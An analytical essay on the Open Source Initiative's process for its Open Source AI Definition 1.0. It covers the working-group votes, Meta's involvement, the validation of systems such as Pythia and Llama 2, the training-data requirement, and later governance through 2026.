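Under rough consensus, a group has to answer an objection and cannot simply outvote it. If an engineer says that a proposed design will fail under heavy traffic, the group must examine the claim, then either change the design or conclude that other considerations outweigh the problem. The engineer has no veto, so the group can go ahead once it has honestly weighed the objection. People who drop an objection because they are tired of arguing do not count as agreeing.

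Some forum members objected that nobody can properly study or modify a model without its training data. Sam compared OSI's vote to voting the butter out of a pound cake. Another member, trained in statistics and operational research, argued that the requirements should follow from the four freedoms themselves, and wanted to read the reasoning of anyone who had voted that the data was unnecessary for study.

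However, the spreadsheet recorded only members' initials, not their reasons. A member might have left the cell blank because fine-tuning seemed sufficient, because they took "study" to mean debugging, or because they had no opinion. These explanations call for different replies, but the totals don't show which one applies.

The question was only partly technical. Engineers can test whether someone can trace a particular bias without the training data, but experiments can't settle how much ability to study a system the definition should guarantee. Under rough consensus, OSI would have had to explain its choice, though it might well have made the same one. Sam wasn't entirely consistent about voting either. He rejected it as a method, then offered to respect the results if OSI did too, because by his count they favoured requiring the data.

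### Meta's employees in the Llama 2 group

Sam objected to having two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group. He complained that the big AI companies had a vote while his own project had none, "like the fox guarding the henhouse". Another forum member suspected corporate capture and suggested that Meta might want a loose definition to avoid a good deal of scrutiny, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open source systems from some documentation duties.

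OSI wanted developers in the process for what they knew. Its page about the process, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists system creators as one of six kinds of stakeholder, alongside regulators, end users and others. Developers had helped to analyse the first four systems, but not the seven that volunteers took on in May 2024, and Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) attributes "wide knowledge gaps" to their absence.

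Members took part in a personal capacity, but OSI adds that their employers, including Meta, were directly involved to "various degrees". Its board report makes this even less clear by referring to people who volunteered "in their official capacity".

The need for inside knowledge justified including Meta's staff in the group but not giving them votes, since they could have answered the group's questions without voting. The same applies to EleutherAI's staff, who made up half of the Pythia group, though the critics in the thread focused on Meta. Employees still have an interest in the outcome when they take part in a personal capacity.

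There is little evidence that Meta gained from the arrangement, since the Llama 2 group's negative votes did not change the datasets' tier and Llama 2 later failed to meet the definition.

### The working hypothesis

With the vote split, OSI tested the more permissive answer on real systems. In its board report, OSI asked whether Pythia would still qualify as open source AI, and Grok, Phi-2 and Llama 2 would still not qualify, if the training dataset was not required.

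OSI wanted to make sure the definition included Pythia. Pythia's dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, so a rule that required the dataset might one day exclude the model. OSI did not want the definition to include xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 or Meta's Llama 2. The test therefore compared the draft's results with judgements OSI had already made.

In the discussion under Joyce's report, Maffulli described a more demanding purpose for the validation phase, which was to confirm that the required code and the description of the data would let a skilled person "recreate a substantially equivalent system". A commenter asked for examples of people doing this, even with a toy model, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

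Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. For each of the eleven components required by then, a reviewer had to find the document that set its legal terms and judge whether those terms allowed people to use, study, modify and share it.

Most reviewers couldn't finish their reviews because the documents were scattered across code repositories, technical reports and blog posts, and some checklist entries covered several things at once. Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack of Google, who reviewed the Allen Institute's OLMo, also felt unable to judge whether licences for anything other than software met OSI's standards. Joyce appealed to developers to supply the missing information. When someone later asked for a final write-up, she replied that "we weren't able to make much more progress" without the developers.

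Maffulli wrote under Joyce's report that if expert volunteers can't find the components, "we can't really evaluate the systems and properly test the hypothesis". By September he was more confident, and wrote in the Open Source Initiative thread that the validation phase had confirmed the hypothesis, "although it was small".

OSI gave its board these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder |
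| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |
| Reviewed, but in none of the lists | OpenCV, Arctic, Viking |

Of the four systems the working groups had voted on, Pythia passed, BLOOM needed a new licence to pass, and Llama 2 failed. The fourth, OpenCV, was assigned a volunteer reviewer but has no published result, so OSI never showed how the definition applies to the one test case outside generative AI. StarCoder2 has a result but isn't on the list of 13 systems and their reviewers.

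### How much the test could confirm

The systems passed or failed as OSI had hoped, which is some evidence in favour of its draft. If Llama 2 had met every requirement except the licence, OSI would have known that the draft was too weak. But the test could not show that people can study or rebuild a model without its training data, because no reviewer tried to.

It also could not show that leaving out the datasets was better than requiring them. Maffulli had noticed "an interesting pattern" in which developers who release their training and data processing code also release their datasets. According to the Open Source Initiative's town hall slides of 31 May, the Linux Foundation's team had already argued that developers who keep their data private are unlikely to share the code used to prepare it.

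This helps OSI in one way, since requiring the code makes the rule stricter in practice than its wording suggests. But if the developers who pass also release their data, a rule requiring the datasets would have passed mostly the same systems. To tell the two rules apart, OSI needed a system whose developer published all the code but withheld the data, and Maffulli's pattern implies there was none in the sample. One critic in the forum thread worried that a company might do this in the future by fixing its licence, publishing a harmless synthetic dataset and keeping the real one hidden.

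Some of the results also depend on the requirement for data preprocessing code, whose support in the votes was uncertain because merging the ballot rows differently could move it across Joyce's line. OSI classed Mixtral as failing because its preprocessing code had no OSI-approved licence, and OSI took that information from another group's online list of model openness.

### What version 1.0 requires on data

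Version 1.0 requires "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires the model's parameters and the code used to prepare the data and train the model. OSI explained why it stopped short of requiring every dataset in the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025):

- Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records, but not to let them publish the records.
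- Copyright law differs between countries, so a dataset that is legal to share in one may be illegal to share in another.
- EU law allows some training on copyrighted works without allowing developers to redistribute them.
- Large datasets nearly always contain some copyrighted material by accident, and OSI did not want such a discovery to cost a model its open source status.

The working groups voted on what people need. They did not vote on what developers can lawfully publish, which is the basis of OSI's reasons for the final rule. A member could have marked training datasets as essential for study and still accepted that rule as the best available compromise. This supports Zacchiroli's description of the rule as a political decision.

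OSI's summaries of the rule sound stricter than "data information". According to the Amsterdam report, a developer must provide the complete training data, or detailed information when the data can't be distributed. In the January 2025 slides *What is Open Source AI*, Maffulli likewise asks for "the actual dataset, when allowed". On that reading, a developer who could lawfully publish a dataset but chooses not to fails the definition.

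Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had been in the Llama 2 group with Zacchiroli, read the rule very differently. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), a message to a Debian mailing list shortly before the release, Zhou objected that developers need only describe their data and can hide the rest. Zhou gave the example of a model that starts to deliver advertisements. Anyone can remove the code that does this from ordinary open source software and recompile the program, but Zhou argued that when a model's data is secret, only the original developer can find the cause and produce a clean version. Zhou asked whether Debian should have its members vote to settle its position.

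Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, endorsed the definition while sharing some of the concern. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* defends the data rule, arguing that releasing full datasets is often difficult and that a stricter rule would disqualify many otherwise open systems. Mozilla also expects the definition to need refinement.

OSI called its position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process. In October 2024 it brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate training datasets, with Joyce as facilitator. The experts also voted, but only to rank their own suggestions at the end of the first day. This was a much more modest use of voting than in the working groups, and it left time for discussion. On the second day, small groups turned the leading ideas into proposals. The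 resulting white paper was meant to accompany the definition, but OSI did not make the definition's release depend on it.

### The feedback survey and later work

Joyce asked for feedback on the whole process in November 2024 and received nine responses, which she summarised in *Feedback Report* (2024). One respondent wished the vote on components had never happened, saying it "was not particularly meaningful" and had reduced the credibility of the process. Another objected to companies that make closed AI systems joining the reviews, while a third wanted more commercial voices. Several praised the openness and steady pace of the work. Nine volunteers from a process with more than 50 can't show how common any of these views was, but the complaint about the vote closely matches what Zacchiroli and Sam had said in public.

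OSI drew a similar lesson in its board report and recommended a longer timeline and other ways of building consensus. It also planned for its AI committee to suggest changes to the text every quarter. In his January 2025 slides, Maffulli called version 1.0 "a conversation starter". He proposed that a new working group collect problems and fix the minor ones in 2025, and that OSI resolve the major ones by the last quarter of 2026.

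In 2025 OSI turned mostly to promotion, policy and data governance. At its Amsterdam talks it asked for more input from people who work on systems other than generative AI, including computer vision, the field that OpenCV had represented in 2024. FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens still opposed the definition a year after its debut, and that OSI responded to such criticism by calling version 1.0 a necessary starting point.

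Maffulli left OSI in October 2025. His permanent successor, Duane O'Brien, took over in April 2026, when the community was "still concerned" about the definition, according to FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026). In OSI's *Hello From The New Executive Director*, O'Brien promised to continue the work with community input and a transparent process.

OSI's next step was a series of small meetings, which it calls salons, about the definition's future. It scheduled the first for Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and another for Barcelona six days later. OSI invites participants to identify where they agree and disagree, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. For Raleigh, OSI wanted "a small group of experts" and asked guests not to share the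 registration link, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon*. In 2024, anyone could volunteer, and members' initials appeared beside their votes. People may speak more freely in private, but outsiders will find it harder to check how OSI uses what participants say.

OSI does not appear to have repeated the 2024 vote or reopened its results. The website menu on OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026), posted on 1 December, still lists version 1.0 as the definition. Maffulli's proposed timetable then had a month left.
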